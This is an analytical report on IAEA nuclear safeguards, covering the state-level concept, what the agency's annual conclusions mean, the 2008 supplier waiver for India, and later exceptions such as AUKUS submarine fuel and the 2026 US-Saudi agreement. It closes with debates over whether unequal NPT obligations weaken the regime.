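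Many states also objected to mentioning the concept in that year's General Conference resolution on safeguards, according to *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law that welcomed the objections. Russia's Mission to the UN has spoken of "serious concerns" about the reform and warned against politicising safeguards. Critics feared that IAEA officials would decide which countries deserved suspicion and inspect them more intensively, although all the countries had signed much the same agreement.

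The agency held six technical meetings with member states in the first half of 2014 and then published a longer explanation, IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not change the interpretation of existing ones. It also listed six factors that it would consider about a state:

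- its type of agreement and the conclusion the agency had drawn about it;
- its fuel cycle and technical abilities;
- the quality of its own accounting system;
- the measures the agency could use there;
- its cooperation with the agency;
- the agency's past experience of working there.

Most of these are technical. Cooperation is the one most open to political judgment.

The critics were wrong if they meant that the concept let inspectors into places that had been closed to them. They had a better case on equal treatment, because a state that agreed to an inspection system in the 1970s may reasonably care how often inspectors come as well as where they may go. The results so far should reassure most of them. According to the IAEA, when it later refined its planning method, the expected number of yearly field checks stayed the same or fell in almost every state where it applied the method.

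The objections slowed the agency and made it explain itself, but they did not stop it. It had tailor-made plans for 53 states in 2014 and for 133 states with comprehensive agreements by the end of 2020. The disagreement also continued, and Hibbs (2020) wrote that Russia and the United States had been drifting apart for about a decade over how the agency was adapting safeguards. So the second premise holds only in a limited form. The agency needs consent for new access, but it can change how it uses the access it already has even when some members, including a nuclear-weapon state, object.

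### What governments refuse

The third premise fits the IAEA's history well. No state has let the agency inspect a working nuclear weapons programme. South Africa opened its programme to inspectors only after it had dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT.

However, governments have let foreign inspectors near their weapons under other treaties. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, and inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. In return for admitting inspectors, each side learned about its main rival. An IAEA inspection of the same base would have given the host much less, because the agency could not show either government the other's missiles. Nuclear-armed states may therefore refuse IAEA inspections partly to keep their weapons secret and partly because they gain little from them.

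States without nuclear weapons also limit inspections. Brazil has no weapons to hide, but it has declined an additional protocol and has long kept inspectors from seeing the design of its enrichment centrifuges. The third premise explains why inspectors do not enter the Khushab reactors in Pakistan, but not all the limits that non-nuclear-weapon states have set.

The argument therefore shows only that a government usually sets the limits of the agency's reach when it signs an agreement, unless the Security Council orders more. The agreement may later bind the government to inspections it has come to dislike. India cannot take a working reactor off its list, and Japan would have to leave the NPT to end its comprehensive agreement.

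### How access becomes a finding

Each year the agency's staff publish conclusions about the states where they apply safeguards. They first make a finding, usually that they saw "no indication" of some kind of misuse, and then draw a conclusion from it, such as that the nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

The second step is only as strong as the search behind it. Suppose that, before any inspection, an outside observer puts the chance that a state has a secret enrichment plant at *p*. If inspectors would detect such a plant with probability *d*, and they find nothing, the chance that it exists becomes

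p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If *p* is 5 percent and inspectors have wide access, with *d* at 80 percent, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If they have little access beyond declared plants and *d* is 10 percent, the chance falls only to about 4.5 percent. If they are not looking for secret plants at all, *d* is close to zero and the observer learns almost nothing.

These numbers are illustrative, because the agency does not publish such probabilities, but its reporting follows the same logic. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the IAEA explains that without the measures in the additional protocol, it cannot give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities. It therefore leaves undeclared material and activities out of its conclusion for a state without those measures.

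The table shows the conclusions for 2024, as the IAEA published them, with the findings behind them.

| States | Number | What inspectors saw no sign of | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | Diversion of declared material, or any undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
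| Other states with comprehensive agreements | 92 | Diversion of declared material | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| India, Pakistan and Israel | 3 | Diversion of safeguarded material, or misuse of other safeguarded items | Those items remained in peaceful activities |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Removal of safeguarded material outside the terms of the agreement | Safeguarded material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

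The agency drew no conclusion for the 15 states with original small quantities protocols, or for the three NPT members that still lacked a comprehensive agreement.

#### "All" and "declared"

The agency's strongest finding, called the "broader conclusion", covers a whole country. To reach it, inspectors compare what the state has declared with their own results, satellite images and other information, visit further sites if necessary, and resolve every inconsistency. Morocco first received it for 2024. Once a country has received it, the agency often inspects its declared plants less intensively, since a government can do little with diverted fuel unless it has a secret plant to process it.

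The weaker conclusion about declared material is not in itself a sign of suspicion. Of the 92 states that received it for 2024, 61 had an additional protocol, but the agency had not finished evaluating them. A state can also lose the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. Ukraine has not had it since 2019 because, according to the EU (2026), conditions outside its control keep the agency from verifying some previously declared material.

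The IAEA can also use the same sentence about a state it seriously suspects. For 2019 it concluded that declared material in Syria had remained in peaceful activities, as it did for the Bahamas. But it also thought a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria had not responded to its calls for cooperation. The two statements are consistent because the conclusion covered only what Syria had declared.

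For 2025 the agency again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the EU. The agency could not draw any conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, including highly enriched uranium, because inspectors had been unable to verify it.

#### Reading the conclusion for India

For 2024 the agency concluded that safeguarded items in India had remained in peaceful activities. This suggests that India was probably not using fuel from reactors such as Tarapur 1 or Kudankulam 1 to make bombs, or secretly using its listed fuel plants for military work. That assurance is useful to Russia, which supplied Kudankulam, and to the countries that sell India uranium.

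The conclusion does not support any inference about the rest of India's nuclear programme. Dhruva and the eight unlisted power reactors could have made plutonium for warheads throughout the year without affecting it. Shortening it to "India's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" would make it certainly false. India also chose which facilities to list, so they are not a fair sample of the others.

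If a government secretly separated 20 kilograms of plutonium at an unlisted plant, from fuel that inspectors had never seen, only one of the four conclusions would be false. In Japan, the separation would violate the safeguards agreement, and the conclusion that all material was in peaceful use would be false. In a state with a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol, it would also be a violation, but the published conclusion about declared material would still be true. In India and the United States, the conclusion would be true and the government would have broken no agreement with the IAEA.

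A clean record with the IAEA thus means less for a state that has promised less. Carlson lists six states that the Board has found in non-compliance, all of which had comprehensive agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. India, Pakistan, Israel and the five nuclear-weapon states are not on the list, but that doesn't show they have been more peaceful. Most of what the Board reported Iraq and North Korea for would have been legal in India.

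### "Diversion" and "undeclared withdrawal"

The conclusion for nuclear-weapon states is the hardest to interpret, because it would be true whether the material stayed where it was or went into warheads after proper notice. For both 2019 and 2020, the IAEA added that nobody had withdrawn material from the selected facilities in France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. It left out China, which implies that China had withdrawn some in both years. The IAEA did not say in its conclusion how much China withdrew or for what purpose.

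The ten facilities that the IAEA selected in 2024 are also weak evidence about the hundreds it did not select. When choosing facilities, the agency considers whether an inspection would meet a legal duty under another agreement, give inspectors useful experience with new methods, or save work later because the material is about to go to a country with comprehensive safeguards. None of these reasons depends on whether a plant is likely to be misused.

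For 2019, the agency reported no sign of the "diversion" of safeguarded material in these states, but for 2020 it changed the wording to no sign that anyone had withdrawn such material without declaring it. The change is noted in a footnote to *国際原子力機関（IAEA）による「2020年版保障措置声明」の公表について* (2022), an annotated translation by Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (核物質管理センター).

The agency does not seem to have published a reason, but the new wording is more accurate. Carlson defines diversion as using material for a purpose that the relevant agreement prohibits. In a nuclear-weapon state, inspectors check only that the government follows the withdrawal procedure, whatever it wants the material for. The old term, "diversion", suggested that inspectors were checking for the same thing in the United States as in Japan.

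The change may also have been part of a general edit. According to 核物質管理センター, the agency replaced "proliferation concern" with "safeguards concern" in the same report, and wrote that it could "optimize" some inspections, where it had earlier written "reduce". The distinction may not have lasted, since JAEA's *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明*, a Japanese summary of the results for 2024, again uses the word for diversion. Either way, the conclusion and what inspectors were allowed to see stayed the same.

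### The refined planning method

The IAEA's newest method for planning inspections does not yet apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or the nuclear-weapon states. The agency finished the method in 2024 to make its state-level plans more consistent across countries.

According to the IAEA, staff first work out the routes by which a state could obtain enough material for a bomb, including diverting it from declared plants and building secret ones. They estimate how long each route would take and class it as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). They set higher detection goals for short routes and for those involving sensitive material such as separated plutonium. Staff then set a target for detecting each step on a route and choose the inspections and other checks needed to meet it. Experts from member states helped define a standard model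 of a secret plant to keep the time estimates comparable.

By June 2025 the agency had written or updated plans in this way for 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. The agency was adapting the method for other states with comprehensive agreements. It said only that it would assess "subsequently" whether to use the method for states with voluntary offer or item-specific agreements.

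The method would need substantial changes for these eight states. Its first step is to estimate how quickly a state could get material for a first bomb, and all eight already have that material. In India, staff would instead have to ask how someone might remove plutonium from a listed reactor or misuse a listed fuel plant. The agency set out those narrower aims for item-specific agreements in 2014, so it has a basis for adapting the method. By the end of 2020 it had also written state-level plans for two of the five nuclear-weapon states, including France.

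## How exceptions are granted and whether they spread

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so most of the pressure on them to accept safeguards has come from countries that sell nuclear equipment. These exporters share a rule about whom they may supply, and in 2008 they made an exception for India. Critics predicted that other countries would demand exceptions too. Several have since received special treatment, although this does not show that India's exception was the cause.

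### The exporters' rule

Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, and the group now has 48 members. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

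At first the guidelines required safeguards only on the exported items and the material made with them. After the discoveries in Iraq, the members agreed in 1992 to supply a country only if it had accepted IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The rule exempts the five nuclear-weapon states but not India, Pakistan or Israel, none of which would accept such safeguards.

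The members left two gaps in the rule. A supplier could still provide what an existing safeguarded plant needed to run safely. The rule also did not apply to agreements made by 3 April 1992 or, for suppliers that joined the group later, to agreements made before they joined. Russia used both gaps to supply India. It built the first two reactors at Kudankulam under a 1988 Soviet agreement, and in 2001 it shipped fuel to Tarapur on safety grounds, although nearly all the other members objected. The group had no way to stop a member that interpreted the guidelines generously.

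### The waiver for India

President Bush could keep his 2005 promise to India only if all 45 governments then in the group agreed to change this rule. The United States presented a draft of the change in Vienna in August 2008, three weeks after the IAEA Board approved India's safeguards agreement. Members proposed more than 50 amendments, and the meeting ended without a decision. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. They wanted regular reviews, a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, and an automatic halt to trade if India tested another weapon.

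The group met again on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly reaffirmed the country's moratorium on nuclear tests, and senior American officials called the governments still holding out. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to give way. China had raised doubts late in the talks but did not block the decision, and the group adopted the waiver on 6 September.

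The waiver allows members to supply India's safeguarded civilian facilities. Besides the separation plan and the additional protocol, it lists India's undertakings to:

- refuse to export enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lack it;
- bring its export controls into line with the group's guidelines;
- continue its moratorium on tests and support talks on a treaty to end the production of weapons material.

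India had made most of these promises in 2005 and had not tested a weapon since 1998, so the group gained little beyond what the United States had already negotiated. India did not have to stop making plutonium for weapons. The waiver does not end automatically if India tests a weapon, although several governments, including Japan's, said a test would end their trade.

The objectors got more of what they wanted on sensitive technology in 2011, three years after the waiver. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for stricter controls, reports that the suppliers agreed that year that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology should have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and, with one qualification, an additional protocol. India has no comprehensive agreement, so the 2011 rule in effect withdrew part of what the waiver had allowed.

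The consensus rule formally gave each of the six a veto, but a small country that used it would have taken the blame in both Delhi and Washington. France and Russia were also eager to sell India reactors.

### Pakistan's claim to equal treatment

Pakistan asked for a similar deal before India's was complete. Bush refused in Islamabad in March 2006, saying that the two countries had "different needs and different histories". One difference was that A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan asked again in 2010 without success. It has since argued that the suppliers should set criteria that any state outside the NPT could meet, instead of exempting one country by name.

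Pakistan did get reactors from China. When China joined the suppliers' group in 2004, it told the other members that it would honour its existing commitments to Pakistan, which they took to mean the first two power reactors at Chashma. By 2010 Chinese companies had agreed to build two more. China maintained that an agreement it made with Pakistan in 2003, before joining the group, covered these too, but it has not published that agreement. The United States said the sale needed a waiver like India's. China never asked for one, and because the group decides by consensus, it cannot rule against one of its members.

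China has since sold Pakistan two large reactors at Karachi and a fifth reactor for Chashma, all using a design that Chinese engineers completed only in the 2010s. If the 2003 agreement was broad enough to cover a type of reactor that did not yet exist, it could cover almost any future sale.

India and Pakistan both applied to join the group in May 2016. Membership would give India a vote on future rules and a veto over Pakistan's admission. China insisted that new members belong to the NPT. Indian officials pointed out that France had been in the group for years before it joined the treaty in 1992, and China replied that France was a founder and had never had to apply. Later that year Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who now heads the IAEA, circulated nine draft commitments for applicants outside the treaty. In one, a newly admitted state would promise not to block other applicants from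 outside the treaty. The members did not agree on the draft, and neither country has been able to join.

Pakistan still objects to the 2008 waiver. In October 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Arabic, it warned that discriminatory waivers and selective safeguards were undermining efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, especially in South Asia, and accused India of building up its arsenal. Safeguards are selective in Pakistan too, since inspectors visit its Chinese reactors but not the ones that make plutonium for its weapons.

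### Fuel for submarines

States without nuclear weapons have also sought special arrangements. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a defence partnership that will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Their reactors run on weapon-grade uranium, and analysts often estimate that each holds about 500 kilograms. At 93 percent enrichment, that contains 465 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly 19 times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

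Paragraph 14 of the standard comprehensive agreement, which covers military uses other than explosives, allows Australia to use this fuel outside normal safeguards. Any state with such an agreement can invoke the paragraph, but none had done so before. Canada came close, but dropped its plan for a submarine fleet in 1989. The state must tell the agency how much material it will use, and the two must agree on reporting and on when safeguards resume. The agency does not approve the military use and receives no secret information about it. These terms leave a lot to negotiation, so later applicants are likely to treat the first arrangement as a model.

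Australia has accepted relatively strict conditions. It will receive the reactors as welded units with the fuel sealed inside, it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the submarines, and it has an additional protocol. China argues that the transfer would violate the NPT. The treaty's text does not clearly support this, because it forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons and other explosive devices but does not mention submarine fuel. China's argument that all member states have an interest in the terms is stronger.

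Brazil opened talks with the agency on its own arrangement in 2022. Its navy started the submarine programme in the late 1970s and plans to use uranium enriched in Brazil to well below weapon grade. This uranium would be harder to turn into a bomb than Australia's, but inspectors would have more trouble tracking it because it would pass through several Brazilian plants before reaching the navy.

South Korea had long wanted nuclear submarines too, and American officials had turned down earlier approaches. When AUKUS began, a senior American official called the sharing of submarine technology a "one-off". In November 2025 the United States announced that it had approved South Korea's plan to build such submarines and would help it find fuel. South Korea will probably need a separate agreement for American fuel, because ordinary American nuclear cooperation agreements rule out any military use.

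### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

The United States long sought two conditions beyond the NPT in its new nuclear cooperation agreements: an additional protocol, and a promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The United Arab Emirates accepted both in 2009. Saudi Arabia refused for more than a decade, which repeatedly stalled the talks. The agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 includes neither condition.

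Instead, the two governments drafted a separate safeguards text for the IAEA to carry out. Inspectors could enter any place on a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. Saudi Arabia would have to allow environmental sampling at these sites, describe each building where it works with the United States on nuclear projects, report its nuclear imports from the United States, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle.

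These powers are close to those in an additional protocol, but they apply only to the listed sites. Suppose the agency learned of a workshop elsewhere in the country that seemed to be making centrifuge parts. An additional protocol would let inspectors ask to visit the workshop at short notice. The US-Saudi text, as the Arms Control Association reads it, would let them visit covered sites and then consult the two governments about what to do next. The text also wouldn't cover uranium mines that Saudi Arabia ran without American help. In its limited coverage, the text works like an item-specific agreement added to a comprehensive one.

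The agency could still use special inspections, which Saudi Arabia's comprehensive agreement allows. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a Potential US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, the gap could be a "fatal flaw" unless the agency is prepared to use them. North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993 shows why the agency might hesitate.

Grossi has defended the text. In September he said that the agency's powers over enrichment, conversion and reprocessing would be "very, very similar" to those in an additional protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). In November he called the result "very satisfactory" for this agreement, but acknowledged that an additional protocol gives more access. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* notes that he was then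 running for UN secretary-general and needed at least US acquiescence. Still, his description is fair for the covered sites, and the critics' objection is about the rest of the country.

The agreement could also lead to enrichment in Saudi Arabia. It requires a two-year joint study, after which the two governments could agree to enrich uranium to 5 percent, and to 20 percent after a second study. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study recommended against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to enrich alone or with another partner. The extra inspections would probably not cover such a plant, although it would have to be under comprehensive safeguards.

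#### What the Board and Congress have decided

The IAEA Board must approve the safeguards text before any joint nuclear work can begin. The Board had the text in mid-November 2026 but had not yet approved it.

In the United States, the agreement takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless both houses vote to block it and override any veto. The administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. House Democrats introduced a resolution against it in September (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026), and two Democratic senators followed in October (Krakoff, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December the senators said they expected a vote within days, but the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both houses, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon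 on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*.

*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, published on 3 December 2026 by AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, predicts that the agreement will come into force later that month. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could still obstruct it. President Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, but the text of the agreement contains no such condition.

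### Whether one exception led to another

Governments often cite an earlier exception when they want one of their own, but this does not show that the earlier exception affected the decision. The table shows separately whether governments cited an earlier exception and whether it affected the decision.

| Later case | Did anyone cite an earlier exception? | Did it change the outcome? | What explains the outcome better |
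|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's request for a waiver | Yes, Pakistan cited India's | No | American interest in India, and Khan's exports |
| China's reactor sales to Pakistan | Pakistan cited India's, but China relied on its 2003 agreement | Perhaps slightly | The two countries' alliance, and China's wish to export reactors |
| India's bid to join the suppliers' group | Yes, India cited France's early membership and its own waiver | No | China's opposition |
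| Brazil's submarine | Little need to, since the clause was already in its agreement | Perhaps the timing of the talks | A national programme over 40 years old |
| South Korea's submarine | Yes, its supporters cited AUKUS | Probably | Alliance, together with a large trade and investment deal |
| The US-Saudi agreement | Critics compared it with India's | Probably not | Commerce and alliance |

The dates do not fit well with the usual claim that China's reactor sales to Pakistan show the Indian waiver spreading. By 2004, a year before Bush and Singh announced their deal, China had already agreed to build the second Chashma reactor. China's legal argument also resembles the one Russia used for Kudankulam. The waiver may still have weakened opposition to the sales, because the United States could hardly argue in 2010 that no country outside the NPT should receive reactors. The other members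 had few means of stopping China anyway.

The timing also counts against a link between the Indian waiver and the Saudi deal. The waiver was already in place throughout the years when the United States insisted on a Saudi additional protocol. The United States dropped that demand under an administration that wanted the business. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". The planned reactors would come from Westinghouse, but those sales are uncertain. The Bush administration made a similar commercial argument for the Indian deal, and no American company has sold India a reactor since.

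South Korea's request for nuclear-powered submarines is the best evidence that AUKUS set a precedent. After AUKUS, the United States could no longer argue that it never shared submarine reactors with countries without nuclear weapons. Still, US approval took four years and a change of president. The precedent made approval easier to justify, but the alliance and the investment deal gave the United States a reason to agree.

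A newer, less famous exception may matter more for Saudi Arabia than India's. The suppliers' 2011 rule has a qualification that Argentina and Brazil needed, because neither had an additional protocol and the two already inspected each other. "Pending" an additional protocol, a buyer may have other "appropriate safeguards agreements" that the IAEA Board has approved. If the Board approves the US-Saudi text, the United States could claim that the text meets this condition. The claim would be doubtful, because "pending" implies that an additional protocol is on its way, and Saudi Arabia has not promised one. The US government's public assessment of the deal's proliferation risks does not address the rule.

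Davenport, who works on non-proliferation at the Arms Control Association, raises the concern in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* that the Saudi deal could itself become a precedent. The United Arab Emirates has the clearest claim to similar treatment, because its 2009 agreement promises terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the Emirates can ask for an amendment, which the United States would have to discuss but not necessarily grant. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman quoted in WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, wanted Saudi Arabia to accept the Emirates' stricter terms, but the clause could instead help the Emirates escape them.

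### Whether exceptions increase inspection

Defenders of these arrangements argue that strict rules often leave inspectors with no access, while an exception gets them into more places. India is their best example. India itself built 12 of the 20 reactors on its 2020 safeguards list. Without the deal, it would have had little reason to let inspectors into any of those 12, and it cannot now remove a working reactor from the list. The deal also freed Indian uranium for possible military use, so more inspection did not necessarily mean fewer weapons.

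The argument is weaker for Pakistan. Each reactor China sold to Pakistan is under safeguards, which raises the number of inspected facilities, but all of them were new. The sales did not open any existing Pakistani plant to inspectors.

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement will cover any it builds, whoever supplies them. The deal would therefore add only the extra access at covered sites. Critics compare this with the additional protocol that the United States used to demand, though Saudi Arabia had refused one for more than a decade, and defenders compare it with what Russia or China might have offered.

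The defenders' comparison is reasonable for power reactors. Saudi Arabia has invited Russian and Chinese companies, among others, to bid, and the suppliers' rules do not require a buyer of reactors to have an additional protocol, so it could buy from either country without accepting extra inspections. The comparison is much less convincing for enrichment. The Arms Control Association points out that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, that both belong to the suppliers' group, and that Russia prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state either, but it could do so under this agreement.

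## Whether unequal obligations weaken the regime

Exceptions matter most if other governments respond by refusing inspections, blocking decisions or leaving the NPT. Diplomats have called nuclear safeguards discriminatory since the 1960s, but they use the word for three different grievances, and a good reply to one may not answer the others. Some object that the treaty gives its members different duties. Others accept this but complain that the nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed in return. Still others point to Israel, India and Pakistan, which never joined and have to accept fewer inspections than countries that did.

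### Different duties inside the treaty

In April 2025 the NPT members in the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, called for equal inspections. Their paper *Safeguards* (Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, 2025) urges the five nuclear-weapon states to accept "full-scope", or comprehensive, safeguards. Inspectors would check that the five do not help others obtain weapons or supply nuclear technology to states outside the treaty. The inspectors would also collect baseline data for disarmament and guard against further transfers of civilian material to weapons.

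Equal obligations could mean two different things. Japan's agreement covers only material in peaceful activities, so an American copy of it would let inspectors into every commercial reactor but not the warhead plants. A companion paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Verification* (2025), calls for safeguards on "all their nuclear facilities", which would include the warhead plants. No nuclear-weapon state is likely to accept that while it keeps its weapons.

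The narrower version could matter a good deal if the five lost the right to withdraw civilian material by sending a letter, but it would change little if they kept that right. China has been building two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu, on its south-east coast, officially to generate electricity. The IAEA does not inspect them, and American defence officials have warned that their plutonium could go into warheads. If China had to keep all civilian material in civilian use, it would have to either give up the option of using the plutonium in warheads or openly declare the reactors military.

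Defenders of the present rules reply that every non-nuclear-weapon state knew the terms when it joined. They are legally correct, since Article III requires safeguards only of those states. The non-aligned states argue similarly when they insist that voluntary measures "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". They are protecting their right to decline the additional protocol, but the United States could make the same argument about its voluntary offer. The group's better argument is that its members have already given up nuclear weapons, so any new duties should fall first on the states that have not.

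### The disarmament bargain

Article VI of the NPT obliges every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. During the treaty talks in the 1960s, non-aligned countries wanted specific steps, such as a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of weapons material. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to negotiate, and the treaty sets no deadline.

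Later statements went further. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must bring the disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as take part in them. At the 2000 Review Conference, one of the meetings NPT members hold about every five years, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

Defenders of the unequal obligations point out that the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,200 in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Critics reply that most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War. China's arsenal has since grown to at least 600 warheads, and nothing has replaced New START.

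The critics currently have the better case on the wording of Article VI, because it requires negotiations and the five are not negotiating reductions. Each blames another for the lack of talks. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), from the Arms Control Association, reports that the United States proposed talks among all five, which a Chinese official called an attempt to shift America's responsibilities onto others. Russia and China criticised the United States for not taking up a Russian offer to observe New START's limits for another year.

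A serious breach of a treaty by one party can entitle others to suspend their own obligations. No NPT member has formally suspended safeguards on the grounds that the nuclear powers have breached Article VI, which covers disarmament. Governments have used that complaint mainly to resist new inspections, and Brazil is the clearest example.

#### Brazil and the additional protocol

Brazil's *National Strategy of Defense* (2008) says the country will not accept any amendment extending the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. An additional protocol does not amend the NPT, but Diehl and Fujii read the passage as confirming Brazil's refusal to sign one (*Brazil's New National Defense Strategy Calls for Strategic Nuclear Developments*). Brazil (2015) argued more directly that members should weigh any new verification duties against progress on disarmament.

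At the 2026 Review Conference, Brazil (2026) called additional protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and said that a comprehensive agreement is all the treaty requires. It also pointed to ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other. By contrast, the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper by eleven mostly European countries, describes a comprehensive agreement together with an additional protocol as the current standard under Article III.

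Brazil is right about the law, but its argument about assurance is weaker. ABACC gives Brazil a second set of inspectors, but Diehl and Fujii note that the ABACC agreement does not open as wide a range of sites to inspection as an additional protocol would. The IAEA finding that Brazil cites covers only declared material.

Brazil also has a motive unrelated to disarmament. Its navy developed the centrifuges that enrich its uranium and wants to keep their design secret. In 2004 Brazilian officials limited inspectors' access to the enrichment plant at Resende. In January 2009 Brazil opposed a proposal to make the protocol a condition of sensitive nuclear trade, and its representative objected to anything that might put the submarine programme under safeguards.

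President Barack Obama's policies were a partial test of the disarmament motive. In 2009 he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, and in 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START. According to *Brazilian Responses to the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review* (2011), Brazilian officials welcomed the change but insisted on much deeper steps, which they did not specify. A government that never says how much disarmament would be enough can keep refusing indefinitely. But the American steps were modest, and Brazil may sincerely have wanted more.

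### Israel and the states outside the treaty

Iran made the complaint about outsiders again in November 2026. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had told reporters that treating Iran and Israel differently was not a double standard, because Israel has not joined the NPT. According to Europa Press' *Teherán rechaza los argumentos del director del OIEA* (2026), he added that he would like Israel and every other country to join. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, replied that Grossi was confusing legal status with impartiality. He said Israel's absence from the treaty should not be a "permanent shield" against demands that it join and accept comprehensive safeguards.

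Grossi is right that a state cannot breach a treaty it never joined, and Israel's refusal to join does not release Iran from its own promises. But Baqaei was partly talking about what the agency should ask of Israel, and the legal reply does not settle that.

Baqaei also objected that Grossi had condemned attacks around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant but had not explicitly condemned those responsible for bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. Ukraine and Iran are both members of the treaty, so membership cannot explain this difference. A better defence is that Grossi has usually avoided naming who was responsible for attacks at Zaporizhzhia too.

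Staying outside the treaty also limits a state's access to nuclear imports. Israel has no nuclear power reactors and normally cannot import one under the exporters' rule, while Iran, a treaty member, has bought one from Russia. India is exempt from that rule only because of a waiver it received in 2008.

#### What the Security Council asked of Israel

States outside the NPT can still have duties from other sources. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. It argued that the duty to negotiate disarmament had become part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward. In 2016 the court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall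 Islands sued, so the court never decided whether the duty binds states outside the treaty.

The UN Security Council can impose duties directly, as it did on Iraq in 1991. Ten years earlier it had made a weaker demand of Israel. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was an NPT member, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. On 19 June the Council unanimously adopted resolution 487. The Council condemned the attack, called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, and called on Israel to urgently put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards.

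The United States voted in favour after negotiating a text without sanctions. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII or set a deadline, and Israel did not comply. After India and Pakistan conducted nuclear tests in 1998, the Council also urged them to stop their weapons programmes and join the NPT, but neither did.

#### The votes in Vienna

Arab states have also used the IAEA's General Conference, where every member has a vote and none has a veto. In 2009 they won a narrow majority for a resolution that expressed concern about Israel's nuclear capabilities and called on it to join the NPT and accept comprehensive safeguards. Israel said it would not cooperate. The table gives the tallies for that resolution and for the later drafts that the conference voted on.

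| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | 16 | Adopted |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | 23 | Rejected |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | 32 | Rejected |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | 27 | Rejected |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | 33 | Rejected |

The Arab states submitted no draft in 2011 or 2012 because they hoped Israel would attend a planned conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference never took place. Support for the resolution fell by only six votes between 2009 and 2015, while opposition rose by 16.

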